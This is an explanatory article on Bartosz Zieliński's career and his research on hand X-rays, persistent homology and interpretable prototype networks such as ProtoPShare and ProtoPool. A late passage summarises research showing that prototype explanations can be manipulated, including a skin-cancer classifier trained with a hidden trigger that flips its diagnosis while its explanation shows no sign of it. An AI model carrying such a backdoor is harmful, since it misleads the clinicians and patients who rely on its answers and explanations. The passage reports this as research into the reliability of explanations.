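# Bartosz Zieliński: career and research in interpretable machine learning

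## Who is Bartosz Zieliński, and what posts has he held?

Bartosz Zieliński is a Polish computer scientist at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. He works in computer vision, mainly on neural networks that show what their decisions are based on. For example, such a network identifies the species of a bird in a photograph and marks the parts of the image that led to that result, each beside a learned example that it resembles. By 2026 he was also director of the Jagiellonian Center for Artificial Intelligence, the university's unit for interdisciplinary AI research and teaching.

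The work matters most when someone has to act on a model's answer. A radiologist can check a program's conclusion if she can see what it is based on; otherwise she can only accept or reject it. One of the two research questions in *Interpretable and sustainable artificial intelligence with intuitive explanations*, the National Science Centre's official summary of a grant that Zieliński led, is how to present a model's decisions to users such as physicians so that they trust the results.

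Many explanations of neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method is used to explain the answers of a network that has already been trained. Such methods often produce an attribution map, which marks how much each part of the image contributed to the decision. They require no changes to the network, but the map may not match the calculation the network performed. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020), which Zieliński co-wrote, warns that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful and fragile. In a model that is interpretable by design, the explanation is part of the calculation. The networks in Zieliński's papers compare patches of the image with prototypical parts, which are learned representations of small image regions such as a red wing, and compute the score for each class from those similarities alone. If a close match with the red wing raised the score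 for one species, that match is part of how the network reached its answer. The grant summary sets aside part of the project for testing whether people understand such matches correctly.

### Degrees and university posts

Zieliński's early career is thinly documented. According to an automatically compiled online profile, he received a master's degree from the Jagiellonian University in 2007 and a doctorate from the Institute of Fundamental Technological Research of the Polish Academy of Sciences in 2012. The profile also lists an assistant professorship at the Jagiellonian University and research visits to Vienna in 2015 and Lisbon in 2019. The university's staff record, *dr hab. Bartosz Zieliński, prof. UJ*, lists publications, conferences and grants but no degree dates or visits, so these dates are probable rather than confirmed. He published a Polish-language article on recognising medical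 images in 2008 and papers on X-rays of the hand over the next several years, which is consistent with a doctorate in 2012.

His present rank is more certain, because it appears in the title of his staff record. "Dr hab." stands for the habilitation, the Polish post-doctoral degree, and "prof. UJ" means that he holds a professorship at the Jagiellonian University, which is a post at that institution rather than the national title of professor. The habilitation probably dates from 2021 or 2022, because he received a small university grant in 2021 as "dr", and the National Science Centre uses the higher degree in its summary of a project registered in 2022. The Centre also gives his full name, Bartosz Michał Zieliński, which helps distinguish him from other researchers called Bartosz Zieliński. He belongs to the Department of Applied Computer Science in the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer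 Science, and the university lists 53 publications by him, the latest from 2024.

Within the faculty, Zieliński works in the Group of Machine Learning Research (GMUM). The group says it does fundamental and applied research in deep learning, including work on generative models, language processing, drug design and medical images. Jacek Tabor, a co-author of *ProtoPShare*, leads the group, and Zieliński is one of the senior researchers who run their own projects within it.

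In 2016 Zieliński joined two grant-funded projects as an investigator, one on the synchronisation of automata (simple abstract machines) and one on the analysis of incomplete data. That year he also began leading his own project on topology in image analysis. He later led the grant on interpretable and sustainable AI, which ran from 27 June 2023 to 26 June 2026.

That last project addressed two problems that researchers often treat separately, explaining models and reducing the waste of retraining them. Zieliński planned to measure how comprehensible or confusing a model's explanations are to people who receive them, and to develop numerical measures that could replace some of the expensive studies with human testers. He also wanted the networks to judge similarity more as people do, so that a model for recognising birds would treat two sparrows as closer to each other than to an albatross.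 A network that learns a new task tends to lose what it learned before, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting, and retraining it from the beginning wastes electricity. The project therefore included continual learning, meaning training on new tasks in sequence without that loss, for models that also produce explanations. He planned to use medical images as the main test of whether these methods work outside the usual collections of bird and car images.

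### Work in industry

The same online profile lists Zieliński at Volantis Systems in 2009 and at Samsung in 2018 but doesn't describe his work at either. His connection to Ardigen, a Kraków company that applies AI to drug discovery, is better documented. *ProtoPShare*, from 2020, and a paper from March 2023 both list Ardigen as his second affiliation, so the connection lasted until at least then.

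The affiliation line doesn't give his job title at Ardigen, and his duties there remain unclear. They may relate to the subject of a paper he co-wrote in 2022, on classifying cells for high-content screening, which is close to the company's business. In this technique, automated microscopes photograph large numbers of cells exposed to different compounds. He has continued to work in this area. The Jagiellonian University's *Registration Form*, a 2026 bid to host a new research centre, lists him as principal investigator of "Interpretable and Interactive Multimodal Retrieval in Drug Discovery". The Foundation for Polish Science supports this project with PLN 3,900,600 from its First Team programme for 2024 to 2028, about four times the size of the grant he won through IDEAS NCBR. The project aims to build a search system that combines images of cells with chemical information and lets researchers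 see and steer how it arrives at its results.

### IDEAS NCBR

Zieliński had joined IDEAS NCBR, a state-funded AI research centre in Warsaw, by March 2023, when a paper listed it as his affiliation and gave his e-mail address there. The exact date he joined is not public. He led a team whose name varies slightly between sources. Kamil Jeziorek, a former intern, calls it "Sustainable Computer Vision for Autonomous Machines" on his web page, while the IDEAS NCBR staff page for Kamil Adamczewski, who supervised doctoral students in the team, has "Sustainable Machine Learning For Autonomous Machines".

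"Sustainable" here means using little computing power and energy. A drone or a robot carries a small computer and a battery, and the team wanted vision models that would work within those limits and leave a smaller carbon footprint. IDEAS NCBR (2024) announced on 11 June 2024 that Zieliński had won PLN 990,600 for this work from the National Science Centre's SONATA BIS 13 funding call. It was the largest of three grants that IDEAS NCBR researchers received at the same time. The examples in the National Science Centre's *Sustainable computer vision for autonomous machines* come from national parks, where a drone might follow the movements of animals, watch for poachers or spot a forest fire early. Drones can already fly such missions, but they need trained operators, and the project aimed to provide some of the perception they would need to operate with less help.

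Part of the plan concerned unusual sensors. During his internship, Jeziorek worked on event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, and on feeding their data into existing kinds of network. Another part concerned reusing models. A model trained without labels on one environment, such as a prairie, should adapt quickly to another, such as a jungle, which saves the energy of training a second model. *Beyond [cls]* (2024), a study of what networks learn by filling in hidden patches of images, acknowledges that the SONATA BIS grant supported Zieliński's share of the research.

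The project also covered active visual exploration, in which a machine with a narrow field of view, such as a robot with a camera, sees a scene as a series of glimpses and must choose where to look. In *Glimpse-Attend-and-Explore*, Seifi, Jha and Tuytelaars (2021) criticized the two usual methods of choosing. Reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and reward where to look, is difficult to train. Maps of the model's uncertainty are specific to one task and work only where the model must produce an output for every point of the image. They used the network's own attention to guide the search instead.

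Pardyl, Rypeść and colleagues (2023), in *Active Visual Exploration Based on Attention-Map Entropy*, also turned to attention. Zieliński is one of the five authors, and this is the March 2023 paper that places him at both IDEAS NCBR and Ardigen. Their model is a transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and computes, for each patch, how much to draw on every other. These weights are positive and add up to one, so one can treat them as a probability distribution and ask how spread out they are. The usual measure is entropy, which *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, writes out for an attention map as

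H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the weight on patch i. Take just four patches. If the model spreads its attention evenly, each weight is 0.25 and the entropy is about 1.39 (with natural logarithms), the highest value that four patches allow. If one patch has a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy falls to about 0.17. A low number means that the model has settled on something. A high one means that it is drawing a little on everything, and Pardyl and colleagues use this as a sign that it is unsure.

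The search then goes round in a loop:

  1. The model receives a first glimpse and makes its best attempt at the whole scene, including the parts it has not seen.
  2. It computes the entropy of its attention for the unseen parts.
  3. It takes the next glimpse where the entropy is highest.
  4. It adds the new glimpse to the earlier ones and tries again, until it has used up its allowance.

Choosing where to look takes almost no extra computation. A transformer computes attention weights anyway, so the designers need no additional term in the training objective to teach it this choice. Pardyl and colleagues report that the simpler training significantly improved results in reconstructing scenes, dividing them into labelled regions and classifying them. Some of the experiments imitated retina-like sensors, which see sharply in the centre and coarsely at the edges. All the experiments used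 public datasets, though, and a drone in wind and changing light is a harder case. The 2026 paper suggests that entropy could also determine how many glimpses to take, since a model whose attention is already concentrated on the object may need only a few.

IDEAS NCBR (2023) credited this paper to the research group of co-author Tomasz Trzciński, not to Zieliński's own team. Two members of Trzciński's group, Adam Pardyl and Grzegorz Rypeść, were to present it at the IJCAI conference in Macau in August 2023. Developing new methods of active visual exploration also became a goal of Zieliński's group under the SONATA BIS project, awarded the following year.

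No known source gives the date on which Zieliński left IDEAS NCBR or explains how the centre's reorganisation affected his team. In February 2025, ELLIS (2025), a European network of AI researchers, still listed him as a member of its Warsaw unit, which IDEAS NCBR hosted. He was carrying out the SONATA BIS grant there and, with Trzciński and Bartłomiej Twardowski, the unit's part in ELIAS, a European Union project on AI and sustainability. By November 2026, the reorganised centre's work continued under the name of the IDEAS Research Institute. Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026) reported that the institute was the only Polish partner in a new virtual institute for AI research across 17 countries. Sektor 3.0's *prof. dr hab. inż. Tomasz Trzciński* lists Trzciński as the IDEAS Research Institute's director of research and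 development, but there is no comparable notice for Zieliński.

### The Jagiellonian Center for Artificial Intelligence

The Jagiellonian University in Kraków had meanwhile set up its own unit, the Jagiellonian Center for Artificial Intelligence (JCSI in Polish), with Zieliński as director. The center's website does not include its founding date or the date of his appointment, but it lists a video in which he speaks, as director, about its establishment, so he has probably led it from the start or nearly so. He was certainly director by 22 April 2026, when he took part in that role in a conference on AI and mental health. The same day, the center announced four strategic areas and a support system for AI projects in its *News* section.

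The job involves more than running a laboratory. The Jagiellonian Center for Artificial Intelligence's *About us* lists eight tasks, the first of which is research. The center is also expected to train students, doctoral candidates and staff to use AI tools, advise on a suite of such tools for the university's employees, and bring AI into the university's administration and every field of science there. It is also expected to find partners outside the university and apply for grants, including money for computing equipment.

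Its research overlaps heavily with GMUM's. The university's registration form describes work on medical images, interpretable models, drug discovery and continual learning, and refers readers to GMUM's website for current projects. The form is a bid to host a Dioscuri Centre of Scientific Excellence focused on AI in medicine, with Zieliński as the contact for applicants. It is meant to attract a strong candidate, so its praise of the place needs some discounting, but the resources it lists are fairly concrete: Nvidia H100 and A100 processors, access to Poland's PLGrid network of supercomputers, and a partnership in Gaia AI Factory, a European computing initiative. The Jagiellonian University also names the University of Oxford and the Mila institute in Quebec among the research partners, and Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca among the companies.

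Much of Zieliński's work as director so far has been bringing together people from different faculties. On 29 June 2026 he opened "Let's Get to Know Each Other", the first in a series of meetings called "AI at JU". The rector and two vice-rectors attended, according to the Jagiellonian Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Start*.

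## How did his research move from medical images and topology to interpretable networks?

In his early papers on hand X-rays, Zieliński used programs that followed explicit rules he and his colleagues had worked out. He later moved to neural networks, and then to explaining them.

### X-rays of the hand

In his doctoral thesis, *Techniki wykrywania wybranych objawów chorób reumatycznych na podstawie zdjęć rentgenowskich rąk*, Zieliński (2011) wanted to speed up the tedious work of examining hand X-rays for signs of rheumatic disease. Rheumatologists have to tell inflammatory joint disease, such as rheumatoid arthritis, from the degenerative kind that most people develop in old age, because untreated inflammation can do severe and permanent damage. In the early stages they rely heavily on X-rays of both hands, which a radiologist must examine joint by joint. Zieliński looked for erosions,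 which are places where bone has been lost, usually through inflammation, and osteophytes, which are bony outgrowths typical of degeneration.

The software first found the metacarpals, the long bones of the palm. From there it traced the left and right edges of the bones in each finger. It located the joints by searching along those edges for gaps between bones, then traced the two facing bone surfaces inside each joint. Zieliński built typical bone sizes from the medical literature into the software and left out unusual cases, such as hands with a missing finger or a metal screw.

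To detect disease, the program examined the shape of each traced surface in one of two ways. It could draw tangents along the outline and measure how much their angles varied, since a dent or bump changes the outline's direction. Or it could turn the outline into a string of simple convex and concave pieces and check the string against a small grammar. An erosion usually appeared as a concave piece between convex ones.

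The thesis used X-rays of 60 patients: 20 healthy, 20 with degenerative disease and 20 with inflammatory disease. One radiologist marked the joint surfaces and signs of disease in the index and middle fingers, and a more experienced one corrected the marks. The program located 691 of 702 joints correctly. Detecting disease was much harder. On the test images, the grammar found 9 of the 13 surfaces with erosions but wrongly flagged 128 of the 344 without them. Zieliński blamed much of the error on inaccurate tracing, because the same grammar did better on outlines drawn by radiologists.

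Zieliński, Skomorowski and colleagues described the mature system in *Computer aided erosions and osteophytes detection based on hand radiographs* (*Pattern Recognition*, 2015). It located 98.3% of joints, and its outlines were on average 0.094 to 0.157 mm from the radiologists' outlines. Sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it detected) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly identified as healthy) were around 70% in most tests. The researchers call this a possible basis for diagnosis, which seems generous because the system missed about three in ten diseased cases. But a radiologist could easily check an alarm, because it referred to a visible dent or bump at a known place on the bone.

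### Persistent homology and the bag of words

Zieliński's topology project ran from 14 June 2016 to 13 June 2020. Its title, in the Jagiellonian University's record, translates as "Detectors and descriptors of characteristic points based on topological information". Characteristic points are distinctive spots in an image, such as corners, which programs use to compare images. Topology describes shape more generally than an outline does, using features such as separate pieces and holes, which survive stretching and bending.

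Persistent homology records the scales at which such features exist. Take, for example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 and a fifth point at a distance of 3 from the nearest corner. Join any two points that are at most r apart, fill in every triangle whose three sides are present, and let r grow from zero.

  - At r = 0 there are five separate pieces.
  - At r = 1 the sides of the square appear. The four corners become one piece, so three pieces vanish, and the square encloses a hole.
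  - At r = 1.41 the diagonals appear, triangles fill the square, and the hole vanishes.
  - At r = 3 the fifth point joins the rest and another piece vanishes. The last piece never does.

Each feature's birth and death form a pair of numbers. Here the pairs are (0, 1) three times, (0, 3) once, and (1, 1.41) for the hole. The persistence diagram plots these pairs as points. A feature's persistence is its death minus its birth, and long-lived features are usually more informative than short-lived ones. The hole in the example has a persistence of only 0.41. A large ring of closely spaced points would produce a hole that lasts much longer.

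The difficulty is that one diagram may have five points and the next five hundred, while most machine-learning methods need inputs of a fixed length. Zieliński, Lipiński and colleagues (2018), in *Persistence Bag-of-Words for Topological Data Analysis*, which they presented at the IJCAI conference in 2019, borrowed a solution from text and image search. They pooled the points of all the training diagrams, with each point given as birth and persistence, and grouped them into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a "codeword". To encode a new diagram, one counts how many of its points lie nearest to each codeword. (They ignored features that never die.)

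Suppose the clustering produced codewords at (0, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 0.5). The diagram above would become the vector [3, 1, 1], and a diagram with five hundred points would also become a vector of three numbers. The method then takes square roots, so that a few very large counts don't dominate, and rescales the result to length one, which gives about [0.77, 0.45, 0.45] here.

Counting has a weakness, because a point halfway between two codewords can switch from one to the other after a tiny change in the data. A second version therefore lets every point contribute to all the codewords, more to the near ones. For this version they proved that

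‖v(B) − v(B′)‖∞ ≤ C · W₁(B, B′),

where B and B′ are two diagrams, v is the vector made from each, C is a constant, and W₁ is the total distance one must move the points of one diagram to turn it into the other. Small changes in a diagram can thus cause only small changes in the vector. The guarantee didn't make the method more accurate in practice, and plain counting did better on five of the six datasets.

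The main competitors were kernel methods, which compute a similarity between every pair of diagrams, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of diagrams. The table gives accuracy and data preparation time from the experiment that included all the methods. This experiment used reduced versions of several datasets because the kernels were slow.

| Dataset | Persistence bag-of-words | Most accurate kernel method |
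|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 98.0%, 0.8 s | 98.0%, 133 s |
| Building materials (GeoMat) | 26.7%, 0.3 s | 24.7%, 14,741 s |
| Social networks (reddit-5k) | 46.8%, 0.5 s | 39.2%, 374 s |
| Social networks (reddit-12k) | 32.7%, 0.3 s | 30.9%, 330 s |
| Surface texture (PetroSurf3D) | 79.9%, 1.8 s | 80.2%, 53,831 s |
| Parts of 3D shapes | 90.8%, 5.4 s | 94.2%, 1,995 s |

On building materials, computing time fell from about four hours to a third of a second. The gain in accuracy is less clear, since most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On 3D shapes, plain counting was less accurate than the best kernel, though the stable version matched it at 94.4%. In Zieliński and colleagues' own results for surface texture, a kernel is very slightly ahead, although they write that vector methods beat kernels in every case.

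Each number in the vectors also refers to a known region of the diagram, so a person can see what it stands for, a property that became useful later. In *Persistence Codebooks for Topological Data Analysis* (2018), a longer companion paper, circles strongly activate four codewords for long-lived features, while the points from a torus (the shape of a ring doughnut) fall across many codewords for short-lived features.

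### Bacteria, fungi and multiple instance learning

Zieliński began using deep networks on microscope images well before the topology grant ended. In *Deep learning approach to bacterial colony classification*, Zieliński, Plichta and colleagues (2017) released a public collection of 660 images, 20 for each of 33 species. Because they had so few images, they used a deep network already trained on millions of everyday photographs. They removed its final layers and used the rest to describe small regions of each image. They then summarised these descriptions with a codebook method, related to the bag of words but more elaborate, and passed the summary to a standard classifier.

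The best version was right 97.24% of the time, a strong result for 2017 that probably overstated its accuracy. *Deep ensemble approach for pathogen classification in large-scale images*, a later paper by other researchers, points out that the study had no external test data. The study also split its images randomly between training and testing. Zieliński later warned of a related problem. A model can learn the peculiarities of each preparation (a stained sample on a slide), such as how much empty background it shows, instead of learning to recognize the organism.

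That warning appears in *Deep learning approach to describe and classify fungi microscopic images* (Zieliński, Sroka-Oleksiak and colleagues, 2020). The team used 180 images of nine fungal strains, taken from two preparations of each, and always tested the model on a preparation it had not been trained on. Accuracy on image patches was 82.4%, against 75.9% for the best of the ordinary networks they retrained for comparison. This is lower than the figure for bacteria, but it comes from a stricter test and is easier to believe. The team wanted to skip the last biochemical tests, which would shorten a diagnosis of four to ten days by two or three. They also examined the codebooks with microbiologists to explain the results, so the work already showed an interest in explanation.

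In medical images there is often one label for a whole picture and none for its parts. A pathologist may record that a biopsy contains cancer without marking every cancerous cell. Multiple instance learning treats the picture as a bag of patches and trains on the bag's label alone. In the standard form, a bag is positive if at least one patch is positive. An existing method, attention-based pooling, computes a weight for each patch and takes the weighted average

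z = Σ aᵢhᵢ,

where hᵢ is the network's description of patch i, and the weights aᵢ add up to one. The classifier sees only z. The weights also show a pathologist which patches counted most.

Attention-based pooling computes each patch's weight without regard to the other patches, which is a problem when the diagnosis depends on a combination of patches. For example, one score for bowel inflammation depends on whether a type of white blood cell has entered more than half of the small glands in the sample. In *Kernel Self-Attention for Weakly-supervised Image Classification using Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Rymarczyk, Borowa and colleagues (2020) added self-attention, which updates each patch's description with information from all the others. They also tried several kernels, which are functions that measure how closely two patches are related.

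In a test with handwritten digits, a bag was positive only if it contained both a 7 and a 9. The older method tended to give a high weight to only one of the digits, while the new one raised the weights of both. On the fungi collection, accuracy on whole images rose from 83.6% to 86.0%. On 100 images of colon tissue it rose from 88.4% to 90.8%, and on 1,200 photographs of the retina from 74.5% to 76.3%. These were modest improvements on small datasets, and no single kernel was best throughout. The fungi and colon results came from ordinary self-attention, without any of the new kernels.

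### The turn to explanation

*State-of-the-art in automated image-based species identification systems*, a later review, notes that older classifiers with hand-made features had limited success on images of microbial colonies but were much easier to interpret than the deep networks that replaced them. Zieliński's group faced this difficulty of interpretation when it tried to distinguish clones, closely related strains within one species. Hospitals need to tell clones apart to trace the source of an infection, and the laboratory methods are expensive.

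In *Deep learning classification of bacteria clones explained by persistence homology* (2020), Borowa, Rymarczyk and colleagues photographed 31 samples of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia and sepsis. The samples came from patients in one hospital and belonged to three clones. A network with attention-based pooling identified the correct clone in about 65% of images, compared with 33% for guessing. Each sample contributed one preparation to training and the other to testing, which made the test easier because the network never had to classify an entirely new sample.

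According to the paper, accuracy was not enough because microbiologists commonly assumed that nobody could tell such clones apart under a microscope, so they had little reason to trust a program that did. The attention weights identified important patches, but these showed no consistent visible difference between the clones.

Borowa and colleagues therefore took the two most heavily weighted patches from every correctly classified image and marked the centre of each cell. They treated the centres as a cloud of points, like the five in the example above, and applied persistent homology and the bag of words. In clone C many pieces merged early, which means its cells lie close together. The cells of clone B are more scattered. Measurements of single cells showed that clone A has the largest and darkest cells, possibly because of a thicker outer capsule.

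According to the paper, microbiologists found these explanations convincing, though it describes no formal test of their opinions. The explanations are also post hoc. They show that the clones differ in the patches the network relied on, but the network may have used some other difference in those patches.

Visual probing, also from 2021, examines networks that learn from images without labels. Such a network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, whose meaning is not obvious. Researchers leave the network unchanged and train a small, separate model to predict some property of the picture from those numbers. If the small model succeeds, the representation contains information about that property, though the network may not use it for any particular task. The Jagiellonian University lists a first paper on the method at IJCAI 2021 and a longer one in *IEEE Access*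 in 2023, whose title calls the method a "cognitive framework".

Zieliński and his co-authors gave reasons for parts of this shift. In their work on clones, they needed explanations to win microbiologists' trust. Rymarczyk and colleagues end their paper on self-attention with a plan for "better interpretability, using Prototype Networks", which is the most direct link between the medical work and the prototypical parts that followed. Doubts about post-hoc explanations, raised in *ProtoPShare* the same year, were another reason.

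Zieliński may have given up readable rules for more accurate networks and then set out to make the networks readable too. The order of the publications suggests this, but none of these papers says so, and the stages overlapped. The bacteria classifier appeared in the second year of the topology grant. Work on built-in and post-hoc explanations also overlapped, since *ProtoPShare* and the paper on clones date from the same year, and work on visual probing continued until at least 2023.

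## How do the interpretable networks work, and how well did they do in tests?

Most of Zieliński's interpretable networks are modified versions of ProtoPNet (Prototypical Part Network), which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published in 2019. Zieliński was not involved in that work. His group mainly tried to use fewer prototypical parts and make each one easier to understand.

### From ProtoPNet to ProtoPool

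ProtoPNet uses an ordinary image-recognition network to turn a photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers describing the patch at each position. A prototypical part, or prototype for short, is a list of the same length. The network compares it with every patch and keeps only the best match. In the form that Rymarczyk and colleagues give in the ProtoPShare paper, the similarity is

g = max log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)),

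where p is the prototype, z is the description of a patch, the maximum runs over all the patches, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the result finite. The smaller the distance, the higher the similarity. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

This example uses invented numbers. The photograph shows a northern cardinal, and the network covers only two species, with two prototypes each. Every weight is 1 and ε is 0.0001.

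| Prototype | Species | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crest | Northern cardinal | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Black mask | Northern cardinal | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| Red breast | Scarlet tanager | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| Black wing | Scarlet tanager | 4 | 0.22 |

The cardinal scores 4.19 and the tanager 2.01, which the network converts into a probability of about 90% for the cardinal. The user sees the same sum with pictures that show each patch of the photograph beside the prototype it matched. To provide the prototype pictures, a training step called projection replaces each prototype with the description of the closest patch in the training images.

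A weakness of ProtoPNet is that each prototype belongs to one species. Cardinals have red breasts too, so the network has to learn the same feature twice. The usual test collection, CUB-200-2011, has 200 bird species, so ten prototypes for each make 2,000, more than anyone will look through. Training also pushes the prototypes of different species apart, so two prototypes of the same feature can end up with very different descriptions.

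ProtoPShare therefore compares two prototypes by their responses to the training images instead of by their descriptions. It squares the difference between their similarity scores for each image and adds up the results. A small total means the prototypes are interchangeable, so the method deletes one, lets its class use the other, and combines their weights. It merges a small percentage of the prototypes at a time and retrains the last layer after each round. In one case, it merged eighteen prototypes from seventeen classes into one that represents a belly brighter than the wings.

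With 400 of the 2,000 prototypes left, ProtoPShare identified 74.7% of the birds correctly. A ProtoPNet trained with only 400 from the start reached 72.6%, so it helps to start with more prototypes and merge them. Merging still lowers accuracy considerably, since ProtoPNet with most of its prototypes reached 79.5%. Lin and Wright (2026) later compared the two in *Diverse by Design*, which proposes a rival method. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the prototypes covered the parts of a bird's body, ProtoPShare scored 0.594 and ProtoPNet 0.443. The best version of Lin and Wright's own method scored only slightly higher, at 0.596, but was about seven percentage points more accurate than ProtoPShare.

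ProtoPShare needs a fully trained ProtoPNet before it can merge prototypes. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues removed that stage with ProtoPool, which they described in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) and presented at the ECCV conference in 2022. All classes share one pool of prototypes (202 for birds), and each class fills ten slots from it.

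Neural networks learn by small adjustments, but switching a slot from prototype 17 to prototype 18 is an all-or-nothing change. Each slot therefore begins as a list of 202 probabilities, all about 0.005, which the network can adjust gradually. During training, a technique called Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to the choice and sharpens it until one probability is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. This process is called "differentiable assignment". A penalty discourages a class from filling two slots with the same prototype. When the researchers replaced Gumbel-Softmax with an ordinary softmax, accuracy on a collection of car photographs fell from 88.9% to 64.5%.

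ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. In ProtoPNet, a prototype of leaves or sky can score highly by matching everything in the picture. ProtoPool's focal similarity subtracts a prototype's average response across the picture from its highest response. In one of the paper's examples, a prototype for a striped wing has a highest response of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so it scores 5.58. A prototype of leaves that responded at about 6 everywhere would score close to zero.

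The table compares networks built on the same underlying model, ResNet-34. The car collection contains 196 models of car.

| Network | Birds: prototypes | Birds: accuracy | Cars: prototypes | Cars: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3% | 195 | 89.3% |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% | 480 | 86.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 1,655 | 79.5% | 1,960 | 86.1% |
| TesNet | 2,000 | 82.7% | 1,960 | 92.6% |

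ProtoPool beats ProtoPNet with about an eighth as many prototypes on birds and a tenth as many on cars. The paper claims the highest accuracy on birds, but TesNet, another group's network, is more accurate in the like-for-like comparison. ProtoPool's best single-model result, 85.5%, used an underlying network already trained on a large collection of nature photographs. With the same prior training, ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, reached 82.2%.

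Focal similarity made almost no difference to accuracy. Its purpose was to produce better explanations, so the researchers asked 40 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to look at 60 pairs of images each. Each pair showed a training photograph and the same photograph with the prototype's response drawn over it. The workers answered the question "How salient is the feature pointed out by the AI system?" on a scale from 1 to 5. ProtoPool had a mean score of 3.66, against 2.87 for ProtoTree and 2.85 for ProtoPool without focal similarity. That is a clear difference over 2,400 answers, but the study didn't test whether the patches that stood out also showed people why the network chose one species over another.

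*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) summarises other tasks for which the group used prototypes. ProtoMIL combines prototypes with multiple instance learning, so that the network can identify typical pieces of tissue in whole microscope slides. ProtoSeg assigns prototypes to individual pixels to explain how a network divides a scene into labelled regions. ICICLE uses prototypes in continual learning, where an explanation from an earlier task should still make sense after the network has learned a new task.

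### Do the explanations mean what they seem to mean?

The highlighted patch may not be what produced the score, even if it looks convincing beside the matching patch. A deep network mixes information from a wide area of the image, so the description at the wing's position can also include information about the head or the background. ProtoPNet nevertheless draws its highlight by enlarging the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, as if each position described only its own patch.

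Mikołaj Sacha, Zieliński and colleagues built a test for this, the spatial misalignment benchmark, and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2024. It alters only the part of the image outside the highlighted area, using changes designed to disturb the network. If the highlight contains everything that mattered, the score should stay the same. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) set out the main measures in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. These include the relative change in the similarity score and the change in the highlighted area, which is 0% if the box stays in place and 100% if the old and new boxes don't overlap.

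Janusz and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's similarity scores changed by 23.7% and its highlighted areas by 24.0%, while its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. ProtoPool's scores changed less, by 11.2%, but its highlighted areas changed more, by 31.8%, and its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.0%. The group's own benchmark therefore shows that the area outside the highlight affects the result in both networks. The image changes were designed to disrupt the networks, so ordinary photographs would probably disturb them less.

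People may also misunderstand a highlight that is in the right place. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili tested this in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), again using Mechanical Turk, with six prototype networks and three image collections. In one experiment, workers judged whether a prototype and the patch it matched showed the same thing. They accepted only 43.0% of the pairs from TesNet, the best network, and 31.7% from ProtoPool.

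In another experiment, workers saw the ten strongest prototypes for an image, with their relative strengths and classes, and guessed the network's decision. They were right 85% to 96% of the time for four of the networks but only 48.8% of the time for ProtoPool. Sharing prototypes among classes reduces the total number of prototypes, but it made individual decisions harder to follow here because a strong match didn't point to one class. ProtoPool also depends on many prototypes for each decision. When Davoodi and colleagues kept only the ten strongest, 12% of its decisions on birds stayed the same, and when they kept 100 of the 202, 39% did.

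This is the most damaging result for ProtoPool, though the copy that Davoodi and colleagues tested reached only 49.5% accuracy on cars, compared with about 89% for the original. Their workers also preferred ProtoTree's prototypes to ProtoPool's, the reverse of the result in the study by Zieliński's group. The difference may be partly due to the questions, because Davoodi and colleagues asked for patches that identified the subject, which is stricter than asking for salient ones.

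Schlinge and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, a newer prototype network by another group, and found a similar problem on birds. About 168 of ProtoPool's 205 prototypes were noticeably active in a typical image, and it highlighted more background than the other two networks. On photographs of ten kinds of animal, ProtoPool had only about three active prototypes per image, compared with about sixteen for ProtoPNet. Sharing prototypes may therefore suit coarse distinctions better than fine ones. Their ProtoPool recognised only 67.3% of the birds, well below the original's accuracy. They attribute the gap to changes in the training set-up.

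Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed in *Birds look like cars* that images a prototype network treats as similar need not look alike to a person. They used photographs of cars in the projection step of ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a transformer. The network then classified birds by their similarity to pieces of cars, with 85% accuracy. When the images do look alike, as two birds' wings do, people can too easily assume they know what the network has matched.

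Baniecki and Biecek also trained a PIP-Net for skin cancer with a hidden trigger that changed its answer from benign to malignant, while the explanation gave no sign of the trigger. Both attacks require control over the model or its training, so they don't show that an unaltered network relies on nonsense. Baniecki and Biecek also didn't demonstrate the bird and car result on any of Zieliński's networks. But ProtoPShare and ProtoPool include the same projection step, which doesn't guarantee that the displayed patch has the meaning a person gives it.

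### Clearer prototypes

ProtoQuant, one response to the instability, leaves the underlying network unchanged and learns a codebook of typical patch descriptions before it learns any classes. The codebook is similar to the codewords in Zieliński's earlier work on topology. In the misalignment test, the accuracy of one version fell only from 87.9% to 86.2%, though part of that advantage may come from its more modern underlying network. In the version built on a transformer, the highlighted areas still changed by 20.3%, although the scores hardly changed. Janusz and colleagues attribute this change to inaccurate methods of drawing the highlight.

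When a network matches one yellow belly with another, the user can't tell whether the colour or the shape counted. LucidPPN, by Mateusz Pach, Zieliński and colleagues, has one branch for colour and another for shape and texture, so it can report them separately. In Janusz and colleagues' comparison, it identified 81.5% of birds, against 84.3% for PIP-Net with the same underlying network, and 91.6% of cars, against 88.2%. LucidPPN only resolves the ambiguity between colour and form, and a prototype can still mix different parts of the body.

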